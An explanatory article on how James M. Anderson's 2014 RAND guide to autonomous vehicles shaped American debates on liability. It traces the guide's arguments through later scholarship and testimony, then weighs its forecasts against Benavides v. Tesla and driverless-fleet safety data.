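# Reception and influence of James M. Anderson's RAND guide to autonomous vehicles in debates on AI liability

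## What the guide said about liability, 2009 to 2016

*Autonomous Vehicle Technology: A Guide for Policymakers* is a study of self-driving cars that the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institution, published in January 2014. James M. Anderson led the project and wrote the guide with Nidhi Kalra, Karlyn Stanley, Paul Sorensen, Constantine Samaras and Oluwatobi Oluwatola. It covers safety, congestion, land use, fuel, communications and state law. One chapter deals with liability, meaning who must pay when a car that does some or all of its own driving crashes. Anderson and his co-authors called such cars autonomous vehicles. The term automated vehicle covers the same range, from driver assistance, which steers and brakes but needs a human to watch the road throughout, to cars that need no driver.

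The guide warned that American liability law might delay a technology that saves lives, but it advised lawmakers not to intervene yet. Automated cars were an early case of a problem that now comes up for AI in general, which is deciding who is responsible for harm when software does what a person used to do.

Anderson had practiced law for ten years and had already published on no-fault car insurance and on "the indeterminacy of the economic analysis of tort law," according to RAND's *"Self Driving" Vehicles*, a briefing he gave on the findings. The guide's hardest example also involves that indeterminacy.

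### Three versions of one argument

Much of the guide's liability chapter repeats *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Kalra, Anderson and Wachs, 2009) almost word for word. Kalra and colleagues wrote that report for California PATH, a transport research program of the University of California. They recounted interviews from the early 1990s in which manufacturers told the legal scholar Kent Syverud that fear of lawsuits had already hurt their research.

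RAND soon replaced the first 2014 text with a version that corrected errors in the chapter on state laws but did not change the findings. A new edition followed in 2016. The catalog entry for Anderson, Kalra and colleagues' *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2016) lists the same ISBN as the 2014 text and a matching outline of contents, including liability for drivers, insurers and manufacturers, and mentions no revision of the liability chapters. The wording may still have changed, so it is safest to date the argument to 2014.

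### The law a carmaker faces

In the United States, people hurt in crashes usually seek compensation under tort law, which covers harm caused by another's wrong and is mostly state law. The usual ground for a claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Kalra and colleagues explained "reasonable" with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Their example was a man who drives with bad brakes. If he has a 50 percent chance of causing a $10,000 injury, the expected loss is $5,000, and he is negligent if the repair would have cost less than that. The 2014 guide repeated the example without the formula.

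Carmakers also face product liability, which covers harm from a defective product. Much of it is nominally strict liability, meaning that the injured person need not prove carelessness. In practice the question of care comes back through the definition of a defect:

- A manufacturing defect is an error in making one unit, which departs from the maker's own specification.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a hidden danger.
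- A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every unit has it.

Courts have used two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. This test is a problem for makers of automated cars, whose customers may expect too much. Under the cost-benefit test, also called risk-utility, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Some states follow the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, which tries to systematize the law. In those states, the injured person must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

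### From the driver to the maker

The RAND guide expected few liability problems for drivers. Because human error causes most crashes, it expected automation to reduce crashes and insurance premiums. European insurers were already offering 20 percent discounts for cars that combined lane keeping with adaptive cruise control.

Manufacturers were in a different position. Today an insurance adjuster presumes that a driver who hits the car in front is to blame. But if the car was controlling itself and the person behind the wheel was using the system properly, the guide said, "it seems odd to argue that the driver was at fault." The victim may have no driver to sue and may sue the manufacturer instead. A manufacturer that foresees this can hold the technology back, or it can add the expected cost of lawsuits to the price, in which case fewer people buy.

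A second problem, which makes the first worse, is that many of the benefits go to people who did not buy the car, such as other motorists it avoids hitting. The maker therefore risks paying for crashes its system fails to prevent, but earns only what the buyer is willing to pay for preventing the others. This is the reasoning behind the phrase "inefficient delays," which appears in both the 2009 report and the guide. According to RAND's briefing, slow adoption could result in thousands of deaths.

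One of the guide's examples is an automatic brake that prevents 80 percent of a certain kind of crash and does nothing in the other 20 percent, which happen just as they would have without it. The guide says the victims of those remaining crashes can still sue, and would have a plausible case that the brake had a manufacturing defect because it did not work as designed. That label is doubtful under the guide's own definition, since a brake built exactly to specification, and known to fail one time in five, has not departed from its specification. Even if the label is wrong, a manufacturer might leave the brake out simply to avoid the lawsuits.

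The liability chapter opens with a starker forecast, quoted from *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012) by Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, then both at Arizona State University's law school. They wrote that the technology was "potentially doomed" if enough cases went to trial in which the jury compared the car that crashed with a slightly better version of the same car. After a crash, an expert can nearly always describe a cheap adjustment that would have prevented it, and the cost of that adjustment looks trivial next to a death or a serious injury. They pointed to a jury that awarded $18.5 million against General Motors after passenger air bags failed to deploy, at a time when no rule required the company to fit them.

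The quotation is weaker support than it looks, because Marchant and Lindor ended the passage with a footnote to the 2009 RAND report. Part of the warning therefore came from Anderson's own earlier work, by way of a law review, though the account of hindsight in the courtroom was Marchant and Lindor's.

### The 70 percent system

The 2009 report and the guide both use the same example to discuss which benefits a court should count. A crash-prevention system works 70 percent of the time, but its maker could have reached 90 percent with more time and effort. Someone is injured in a crash that the better version would have prevented, and sues. The question is whether the maker can cite all the crashes its system did prevent or must defend the decision to stop at 70 percent.

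RAND's example gives only percentages, so the crash counts here are illustrative. Suppose there are 1,000 crashes a year of the kind the system is meant to stop. The first version prevents 700 of them and the better version 900. If the better one takes another year to build, waiting for it means 700 more crashes that year and 200 fewer in each year after. The wait breaks even after 700 ÷ 200 = 3.5 further years, provided the first system never improves. If the maker could sell the first version now and upgrade every car a year later, waiting would never make up for the 700 extra crashes.

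If a court lets the maker count every crash prevented, it compares 700 with zero, and the maker will rarely lose. If the court looks only at the better design, it compares 700 with 900, and the maker may have to pay for some or all of the 200 additional crashes that design would have prevented. Anderson and his co-authors feared that a maker facing the second rule might sell neither version, and then none of the 700 crashes would be prevented.

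The generous rule also has a drawback. Suppose both versions are ready on the same day and the safer one is only slightly more expensive. Choosing the cheaper one would then mean 200 extra crashes a year, with no earlier launch to offset them. A court that counts every prevented crash would still weigh 700 against zero and find for the maker, so the threat of liability would give the maker no reason to choose the safer design. Anderson and his co-authors acknowledged this problem but offered no rule for separating the two situations. They called for more research on which costs and benefits to count. Anderson had argued in 2007 that economic analysis of tort law gives no definite answer until someone settles that question.

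### The options and the objections

The most direct remedy was a federal statute limiting or abolishing makers' liability. Congress had done something similar for nuclear power in 1957, childhood vaccines in 1986 and small aircraft in 1994. The guide doubted that Congress would pass such a statute and expected difficulty in defining which technologies would qualify. It also objected on principle, because tort law compensates victims, rewards care and gives injured people a recognized way to prove that someone wronged them. Even if automated cars bring large public benefits, suspending these protections may be a poor way to subsidize them.

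A narrower option was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, including state tort claims. Congress would ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to write performance standards, and would specify that they override state tort law. The authors thought this had most of the first option's faults, and that the technology was also changing too fast for useful standards. A transport official told them that government standards were like "the elephant sitting on the mouse running a race." Manufacturers also could not count on judges to infer preemption where Congress had not made it explicit. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a suit over missing air bags by five votes to four, but in 2011 it unanimously allowed one over a missing three-point seat belt.

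The team's position on preemption had changed. In 2009, Kalra and colleagues suggested that Congress consider preemption as part of a comprehensive federal regime, because it might speed the technology up. They also urged the Department of Transportation to accelerate rules for mature systems such as lane-departure warning. Five years later, the guide left preemption for further analysis.

The RAND guide raised public reinsurance, in which the government backs private insurers, only in case manufacturers had trouble buying coverage. The scheme would follow the model of the 2002 law on terrorism risk. One person interviewed for the guide thought manufacturers could insure the risk in the ordinary way, and the final chapter's list of options does not include reinsurance.

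No-fault insurance pays crash victims through their own insurer, regardless of fault. Twelve states used it, generally barring lawsuits between drivers unless the injuries passed a set threshold. It would avoid dividing blame among drivers and manufacturers, and it would pay victims faster than a product-liability suit would. But Anderson had studied no-fault's record and found that costs had stayed higher than its supporters hoped. He and his coauthors also suspected that extending it was politically unrealistic.

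A legislature could instead adopt an irrebuttable presumption that a human is in control. Every car would then have a driver who was legally responsible for a crash, even if the machine was driving. Some in the industry liked the idea, and one developer said that having an operator in control "allows the industry to move forward." The guide's only stated objection is that this too needs legislation. Its own liability chapter supports a stronger objection, because the presumption would by statute blame a person who had used an autopilot properly, which the authors found odd.

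The authors preferred the remaining option, a cost-benefit test in court, which required no legislation because judges already used such tests. They wanted courts to compare the expected costs of an automated car with those of a conventional car driven by a human, whereas the 1998 restatement compares a design with a better design. Their proposal also depended on courts being willing to hear the evidence. Marchant and Lindor had found that in suits over all-terrain vehicles, courts generally excluded the manufacturer's figures on comparative risk unless the plaintiff had brought up statistics first.

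### The average driver, and advice to wait

This preference rests on a general principle. The RAND authors wrote that policymakers should permit and encourage the technology "if and when it is superior to average human drivers." They meant the benchmark to guide both regulators and judges deciding whether a design was reasonable, and they contrasted it with demanding near perfection before any car goes on sale. They admitted that applying it would take judgment, since a car might do better than human drivers in one respect and worse in another. They did not define the average driver, and the benchmark is easier to meet if the average includes people who drive after drinking. According to the guide, 39 percent of crash deaths in 2011 involved a driver who had been drinking.

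The guide advised states to refrain from legislating. Nevada, Florida, California, Michigan and Washington, D.C., had already passed laws on automated vehicles, and the authors feared a patchwork of incompatible requirements for a technology that had shown no problems so far. They made an exception for distracted-driving laws, which they thought worth updating. A companion summary, RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2014), repeated both the warning against premature regulation and the comparison with average drivers.

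The guide's liability chapter warned that current liability law "may well lead to inefficient delays," but the next chapter concluded that "it is not clear that liability concerns justify any intervention at this point." The two statements are compatible, because a risk can be real and the available remedies still worse. The guide also gave reasons to think the risk was manageable. Manufacturers could insure themselves and pass the cost on to buyers, who would be paying less for their own car insurance. Some delay might also be appropriate for fully driverless cars, whose reliability is very hard to prove. The concern about delay was greatest for systems such as automatic brakes, which help some of the time and otherwise do no harm.

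The evidence was also too weak to justify a demand for new law. Neither chapter contains an estimate of how long the delay would last or how many people would die because of it. The case rested on economic reasoning, on the history of air bags, which carmakers had resisted partly for fear of lawsuits, and on 2013 interviews with 30 people from industry and government. One of them, from a carmakers' association, said that manufacturers "will not shut up about liability," which shows that they complained loudly but not that any of them had shelved a product.

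### What the authors expected to happen

The liability chapter also contains a good number of predictions, most of them hedged. The main ones were these:

- Crashes and insurance costs would fall, and liability would not deter drivers from using the technology.
- Responsibility for crashes would shift toward manufacturers, who would push to keep the driver legally responsible.
- Manufacturers would understate their systems' abilities in advertising and require drivers to acknowledge the limits before they could switch a system on. Some already monitored drivers, and warned them or switched the system off if attention lapsed.
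- Lawsuits would concern warnings, design and the sharing of control between human and machine far more than manufacturing defects.
- Some plaintiffs would sue because a car lacked the technology.
- Courts would be unlikely to treat automated driving as an "ultrahazardous" activity, for which the operator is liable however careful.
- No-fault insurance might become more attractive.
- Wireless links to cars, and the data they send back, might widen a maker's duty to warn owners of newly discovered risks.
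- If NHTSA issued rules, makers would probably claim preemption, and the Supreme Court would be cautious about granting it.
- Companies might sell rides instead of cars, partly to limit their liability by contract.
- Legal standards would become clearer as the technology gradually reached the market. Until then uncertainty could itself cause delay, because courts can settle the law only after someone has sold the cars and someone else has sued.

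## How American lawmakers, lawyers and scholars used the guide, 2014 to 2018

Anderson and his co-authors warned about liability but also advised leaving the law alone, so later readers could draw on either point. Congress more or less ignored both and used the guide for its account of safety benefits. Lawyers did read the liability chapter, but some paid more attention to the warning than to the advice.

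### Congress and the highway lawyers

Nidhi Kalra, one of the guide's authors, testified before a House subcommittee in February 2017 (RAND testimony CT-463). *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Kalra, 2017) cites the guide twice on safety, first on how automated vehicles could avoid common human mistakes and then on the risk of crashes caused by cyberattacks. Her main subject was how to show that a car is safe before it goes on sale, and she told the subcommittee that nobody had a proven, practical way to do it. American drivers have about 1.12 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, so a test fleet would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate anything about deaths.

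Kalra also told the subcommittee that it "seems sensible" to allow the cars once they are judged safer than the average human driver. She went further than the guide by adding that one could argue for allowing them even earlier, if time on the road would make them improve faster.

Three months earlier, she had testified at the U.S. Senate's 2016 hearing *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution*. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired it, credited RAND in her opening statement with "a lot of work" on what the technology could do for older people. Collins named no publication, so her remark is evidence of RAND's standing but not a citation of the guide.

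Some passages that resemble the guide came from other sources. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017), a briefing for members of Congress, discusses how owners, operators, passengers, manufacturers and suppliers should share responsibility when nobody is driving. This point comes from federal transport guidance, and the briefing does not mention RAND there. It also describes a "patchwork" of state laws, which the guide had warned about, but that concern was common by 2017. Twenty states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on automated vehicles by then, so many legislatures had not followed the guide's advice to wait.

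The liability chapter reached one official readership, highway agencies, through a legal digest published by the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), which commissions studies for them. In *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles*, Glancy, Peterson and Graham (2016), of Santa Clara University's law school, cited the guide for the expected shift of liability from drivers to manufacturers and quoted its line about "inefficient delays." They also drew on it to discuss the "weak spot" where control passes between human and machine. They built on this last point to predict that early lawsuits would blame drivers for switching the automation on in the wrong place or at the wrong time, and then draw in manufacturers for failing to warn them.

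Glancy and colleagues sorted earlier writers into two groups. The first, in which they placed the guide, worried that juries would overrate the risks of automated cars and asked whether Congress should limit or preempt liability. The second, in which they placed a paper by John Villasenor, trusted the courts. This grouping is fair to the guide's warning but obscures how similar its recommendations were to Villasenor's. *Legal Landscape*, another report from the same program, NCHRP, lists the guide in its references as directly cited, but the list doesn't show how the report used it.

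### Villasenor's case for existing law

Villasenor published his paper, *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, with Brookings, a Washington research institute, in April 2014, three months after the guide. He cited the guide in his survey of the literature and again for the idea of a federal law that would "flatly limit liability," adding that the RAND team saw the drawbacks. On preemption, he quoted a 2009 suggestion by Kalra and colleagues that Congress consider it. He thought this would be a mistake, "to put it mildly." But the RAND team had already moved from that suggestion to asking for more analysis, so he was arguing mainly against a position they no longer held.

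He trusted the courts because judges had applied product liability to one new technology after another since the middle of the twentieth century, and their decisions had shaped the restatements and state statutes. A federal rule would require Congress to guess the right standard in advance and would impose any mistakes on every state. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, he thought an ordinary carmaker should not be liable for a self-driving system that another company installs later, as laws in Florida, Michigan and Washington, D.C., already provided. He also expected federal safety standards eventually, and thought state courts would probably use them to judge whether a design was reasonable.

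Villasenor and the RAND authors largely agreed on what to do in 2014, but disagreed about whether liability was likely to slow the technology down. His main counterexample was electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It saved more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010, and courts handled it without great difficulty. This is good evidence against the guide's worry about systems that help only some of the time. It is weaker evidence about cars with no driver, because stability control leaves a person in charge. Carmakers introduced it in the mid-1990s, yet more than 70 percent of vehicles on the road still lacked it in 2010. Liability may have had nothing to do with that delay, but the example shows that a technology can survive lawsuits and still spread slowly.

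Some history also counts against his view. Sellwood (2017), in *The Road to Autonomy*, a student comment in the *San Diego Law Review*, pointed out that courts went on applying horse-and-buggy rules for decades after the car arrived. One of her sources was a 1936 article by Richard Nixon, then a law student. She wanted legislators to act early, and eventually to make the vehicle a legal person that could be held liable, much like a corporation. Few readers will accept that last proposal, but her history shows that courts can eventually adapt and still serve people badly in the meantime.

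### The trial lawyers' reading

Lawyers who represent injured people had a stake in any limit on lawsuits. Their national association, the American Association for Justice, argued in *Driven to Safety* (February 2017) that courts should handle crashes involving automated cars, as they had handled cases involving elevators, autopilots and surgical robots. *Driven to Safety* used RAND's work in three places, with varying accuracy.

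The first is a quotation from the guide's 2016 edition, which still conceded that if courts credit a manufacturer with every crash its system prevents, the result "may also undermine incentives for safer product design in the short run." The association quoted this correctly but framed it less carefully, putting it under a heading about "immunity proponents" and describing RAND as "espousing the benefits of restricting manufacturer liability." The guide had in fact argued against a federal limit, and its advice not to intervene would have supported the association's case better than the sentence it chose.

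Second, the association used Anderson's earlier research to argue against no-fault insurance. Citing a 2010 RAND summary, it reported that premiums in no-fault states had risen over 20 years to 50 percent above those in states with ordinary tort law. Insurers were paying for more medical services, and at higher prices. The association also cited a finding from the full study, by Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll, that premiums fell by 10 to 30 percent in states that repealed no-fault.

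The guide drew the same lesson about cost, and its preface lists the 2010 study. But the figures are not conclusive for automated cars, because automation could reduce the number of injuries, even though it would not lower the medical bill for a given injury. The guide also valued no-fault for avoiding disputes over blame, a benefit that premiums do not measure. The association's better objection concerned incentives. No-fault had protected bad drivers at the expense of good ones, and a version that paid victims without charging the manufacturer would protect bad designs in the same way.

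The third use, in 2017, was out of date because it relied on a forecast that its authors had already revised. The association wrote that RAND had "already signaled how corporations could use federal preemption to their advantage." It then quoted a prediction that courts would probably block state claims that conflicted with a federal regulation's purpose, as the Supreme Court had done in the air bag case of 2000. The association's footnote shows that this prediction came from Kalra and colleagues in 2009. Two years later the Court allowed the seat belt suit, and the guide then predicted that the Court would be cautious about preemption.

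The association's wider case against preemption does not depend on the quotation. Federal agencies can be slow, and it noted that only 8 million of 70 million recalled Takata air bags had been replaced. Lawsuits also uncover defects that regulators miss, and without lawsuits injured people would bear costs that manufacturers should pay.

The association rejected the claim that liability was holding the technology back. It counted 19 companies planning automated or nearly automated vehicles within a few years, and noted that Google, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had promised to accept full liability. This is a serious problem for the guide, which had little evidence of delay. But the plans did not guarantee that the vehicles would arrive on time, and nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved under a different law. The promises may also be weaker than they sound. The association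 itself complained that Google admitted only "some responsibility" after one of its cars pulled out in front of a bus in February 2016.

The American Association for Justice preferred strict liability in the long run. It argued that proving a defect in software that has learned from data takes experts and access to the company's records, and that the cost makes sense only when someone has died or been severely injured. If the manufacturer paid for every crash its cars caused, a person with a broken wrist could recover damages too. But the association was vague about the rule it wanted. In one passage the manufacturer pays for all crashes its cars cause, and in another the test is whether the product was unreasonably dangerous by a consumer's expectations, so the parties would still have to argue over whether the car was defective. The association also said that strict liability might not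 be needed even in the near future, and its advice to legislators for the time being was close to the guide's.

### Hubbard's objection, and a reply

The association also quotes a more serious challenge to the guide's preferred remedy. In *"Sophisticated Robots"* (2014), F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued that manufacturers will not escape liability just because their cars are safer overall than cars with human drivers. Even if combining adaptive cruise control with lane centering makes driving safer, he wrote, the manufacturer is liable when "a reasonable alternative design for the system could have prevented the injury." Otherwise, a company that sold a poor version of stability control could defend it by pointing to cars that had none. The passage argues against the same idea as the guide's but does not mention the guide, so it is not a documented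 reply to RAND.

The objection seriously weakens the guide's proposal that courts compare an automated car with a conventional one. In the American Association for Justice's example, automated cars that killed 20,000 people a year would still be an improvement, because about 35,000 died on American roads in 2015. A court that looked only at the total would have no reason to ask whether a cheap change could have saved some of the 20,000.

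The best reply on the guide's behalf is to give up the comparison with human drivers as a complete defense and use it only to measure the harm caused by delay. Under Hubbard's rule, the alternative design must be reasonable. If it would have taken longer to build, a court should count the crashes during the delay as a drawback of that design.

The guide's 70 percent system shows how this would work, again with 1,000 crashes a year. Suppose the better system needs d more years of development, and the first system would otherwise stay in use, without an upgrade, for T years after the better one is ready. Waiting costs 700 × d crashes and saves 200 × T. On crash numbers alone, the manufacturer should have waited only if

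200 × T > 700 × d, or T > 3.5 × d.

If both systems are ready on the same day, d is zero and the manufacturer has no excuse for selling the worse one. The guide's broad test got this case wrong. If the better system was a month away, the manufacturer can defend selling the first one immediately only if it upgrades the cars within about three and a half months of the better one's arrival. If it was a year away, the manufacturer has three and a half years to upgrade them. The rule therefore keeps the pressure to improve that Hubbard wanted and still protects a company that launches early and updates its cars promptly.

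Proof would still be difficult under the rule, because a court would have to estimate d after the crash, with the hindsight that worried Marchant and Lindor. Hindsight is a bigger problem for software, because discovering a correction may take months even if writing it takes minutes. The rule also means that a person hurt in one of the 200 avoidable crashes gets nothing from the manufacturer if the early launch was reasonable.

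Strict liability avoids both problems because the court no longer compares designs. Suppose each crash costs $20,000 and drivers' insurers now pay for all 1,000, or $20 million a year. If every car had the first system and the manufacturer were responsible for the remaining 300 crashes, it would pay $6 million. It could add that to car prices while insurance premiums fell by up to $20 million, so buyers would save money overall, provided insurers passed on their savings. The better system would cut the manufacturer's bill to $2 million, giving it a reason to improve without any trial about alternatives. The argument is much weaker for automatic brakes than for self-driving cars, because a human driver usually caused the crash that the brake failed to prevent.

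In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, without proof of a defect. This scheme would replace ordinary tort suits. Like the guide's no-fault option, it would compensate victims without a dispute over fault, but it would make the manufacturer pay. The similarity is not evidence that Abraham and Rabin took the idea from RAND.

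### Owners and fleets

All of these writers were mainly concerned with drivers and manufacturers. When the guide came out, a reviewer on the website Driverless Future complained that this focus left out the car's owner and whoever maintains it. A worn sensor or a neglected software update can cause a crash even when neither the design nor the passenger is at fault. The reviewer also thought the guide contained little about companies that run fleets of driverless taxis, but called it "an excellent read" and praised its account of American liability law.

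The reviewer was right that one of the guide's options, an irrebuttable presumption that a human is in control, could not work for such fleets, because their taxis have nobody at the wheel. The American Association for Justice did not discuss the guide's version of the presumption, but it gave a reason to doubt the idea even when a driver is present. In a federal study, people took an average of 17 seconds to respond to a request to take back control, and a car traveling at 60 miles per hour covers more than a quarter of a mile in that time. The association used the anthropologist M.C. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person whose role in an automated system is to absorb the blame.

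The reviewer was less convincing in calling it "far-fetched" that people might not buy the technology because so much of the benefit goes to others. This is ordinary economics, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Figures in the Brookings paper suggest that insurance could reduce it. Volvo's XC60, which had automatic low-speed braking, generated 33 percent fewer claims for injuries to other people. If insurers lower premiums to match, owners receive part of the benefit that the guide expected to go to others.

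The complaint about fleets also needs qualifying, because the guide did foresee companies selling rides under contracts that limit their liability. By 2017 the association could point to Uber, whose terms of use required customers to take disputes to private arbitration. Such a contract binds only the passenger who accepts it, and the guide did not work out what a fleet's owner would owe a pedestrian or cyclist hit by one of its cars.

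## Which forecasts held up, 2018 to 2026

The guide was better at predicting what lawsuits over automated cars would be about than how those suits would affect the industry. In 2025 an American jury, on grounds the guide had named, made a carmaker pay for a crash that its customer had mostly caused. But the worst setbacks to driverless cars came from crashes and regulators, and there is little sign that fear of lawsuits kept them off the road.

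| Forecast | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Liability shifts from drivers to makers | Mixed: the shift has begun, slowly |
| Fear of liability delays the technology | Failed on present evidence |
| Lawsuits concern design, warnings and shared control | Held |
| Makers understate what their systems can do | Mixed: strict warnings, boastful advertising |
| Companies sell driverless rides | Held |
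| Crashes and insurance costs fall | Mixed: fewer claims, no proven savings for drivers |
| No-fault insurance becomes more attractive | Failed so far |
| Courts hesitate to find preemption | Untested |

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot held the car to 45 miles per hour on that rural road until McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

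Much of the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) favored Tesla. McGee, the driver, admitted that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed, and that he knew stopping at signs was his job. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car.

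Other evidence also counted against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee about them nor braked. The owner's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, and he often restored Autopilot by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. Tesla recorded all this without significantly restricting him. The guide had suggested that data sent back from cars might widen a maker's duties, and the plaintiffs used such data to show what Tesla knew.

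Benavides's estate and Angulo claimed a design defect, a failure to warn, a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. The verdict rested on design and warnings, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features:

- a location check that would have blocked Autopilot on that road
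- a camera to make sure the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

This is close to what the guide predicted, including that some people would sue over technology a car lacked. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* lists the case among several suits over inattentive Autopilot drivers, in which Tesla's strategy was to blame the driver.

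### The award and the appeal

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which argues for reversal, notes that the jury assigned McGee 67 percent of the fault in August 2025. Tesla got the other 33 percent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Together these are a third of the total compensatory damages of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla faced about three quarters of all damages with a third of the fault. McGee had settled separately for an undisclosed amount.

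Tesla soon asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, their fallback request is to cut the punitive award to three times "net" compensatory damages, meaning Tesla's own share, which would reduce it to about $128 million. The $200 million award would fit under the same limit if it were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, since it is only about 1.6 times that amount.

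The Chamber's brief contains the most developed argument for Tesla. Florida courts judge a design by the knowledge available when the maker built the product, and the Chamber argues that in 2019 the three features were neither standard in the industry nor expected by ordinary buyers. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make a car stop for threats that don't exist and cause a rear-end crash. The Chamber warns that makers will abandon driver assistance altogether if they must pay for omitting such features.

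The point about phantom braking is good. The argument is weaker on the location check, because Tesla had already told owners where not to use automatic steering and needed only to enforce its own limit. It is less clear whether enforcement would have prevented this crash, given what the plaintiffs' experts conceded. The brief's claim that McGee "overrode every safety feature" is also overstated. According to the court, both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree but disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking.

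The plaintiffs compared the Model S with a better-equipped Model S, as Marchant and Lindor had feared, rather than with an ordinary car, the guide's preferred comparison. The Chamber's warning about lost innovation closely resembles the guide's point about "inefficient delays," but the Chamber's table of authorities lists no RAND publication.

The case supports only part of the forecast about who pays. According to the guide, it would be odd to blame a driver who had used an autopilot properly. McGee had not used it properly, and the jury still made Tesla pay, which goes further than the guide's example, though the jury put most of the fault on McGee. The guide also predicted that legal standards would become clearer as cars reached the market. This case suggests that happens very slowly, since the verdict came more than six years after the crash and the law remains unsettled while the appeal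 continues.

### Warnings and advertising

The guide predicted that makers would play down their systems in advertising and make drivers acknowledge the limits before use. Tesla required such an acknowledgment. Drivers had to enable automatic steering on the touchscreen while parked, and a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they used it.

Before McGee bought his car, however, Tesla aired a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that "the car is driving itself." In 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. When Fortune (2025) covered the trial, Musk was still suggesting that Tesla's more advanced system let cars drive themselves, although regulators had warned that such claims could lead to overreliance and deaths.

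It is less clear how much this affected McGee. Electrek says Tesla's marketing made him think he could use his phone while driving. According to the court's order, there was no evidence that he saw the commercial, and he did not believe Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. But he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas without their hands, and he thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car.

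The forecast assumed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain a company's publicity, but Tesla's commercial reasons for boasting were evidently stronger. Tesla's conduct does not show how the whole industry behaves, but the company was prominent enough that the forecast missed something important.

### Driverless fleets and their safety record

The prediction that companies would sell rides has held. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis commercially, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have followed. The guide suggested that companies would do this partly to limit their liability. That motive remains unproven, since they may also want to keep control of expensive vehicles and their maintenance.

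Fleets have also produced the best evidence on safety. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles driven with no human at the wheel. The study compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using data from 500,000 insurance claims and more than 200 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims per mile, according to the Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

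Waymo helped to write the study, but claims are a useful measure because someone outside the company has to file them. They provide little evidence about deaths, however. At the national rate that Kalra gave Congress, human drivers would be expected to have 0.28 fatal injuries in 25.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would prove almost nothing. By April 2026, American driverless vehicles had logged more than 200 million commercial miles, a distance over which human drivers would still be expected to have only about two deaths.

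Waymo comfortably passes the guide's average-driver benchmark on injury claims, but claims data can miss other failures. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have delayed emergency crews, worsened traffic jams and driven through construction zones. The guide's benchmark provides no way to weigh these failures against prevented collisions.

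Evidence of lower insurance costs is harder to find. Fewer claims should eventually make cover cheaper, but the results for a taxi fleet do not show that private owners are paying less. Damaged sensors are also expensive to replace. Some experts RAND interviewed for a 2020 study thought this would keep the industry's total costs about the same despite fewer crashes.

### What caused the delays

Two companies, one of them Uber, had setbacks serious enough to test the main concern raised in the guide. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped its tests, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to run them. Federal crash investigators blamed the driver's inattention and criticized Uber's safety procedures. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within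 two weeks and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

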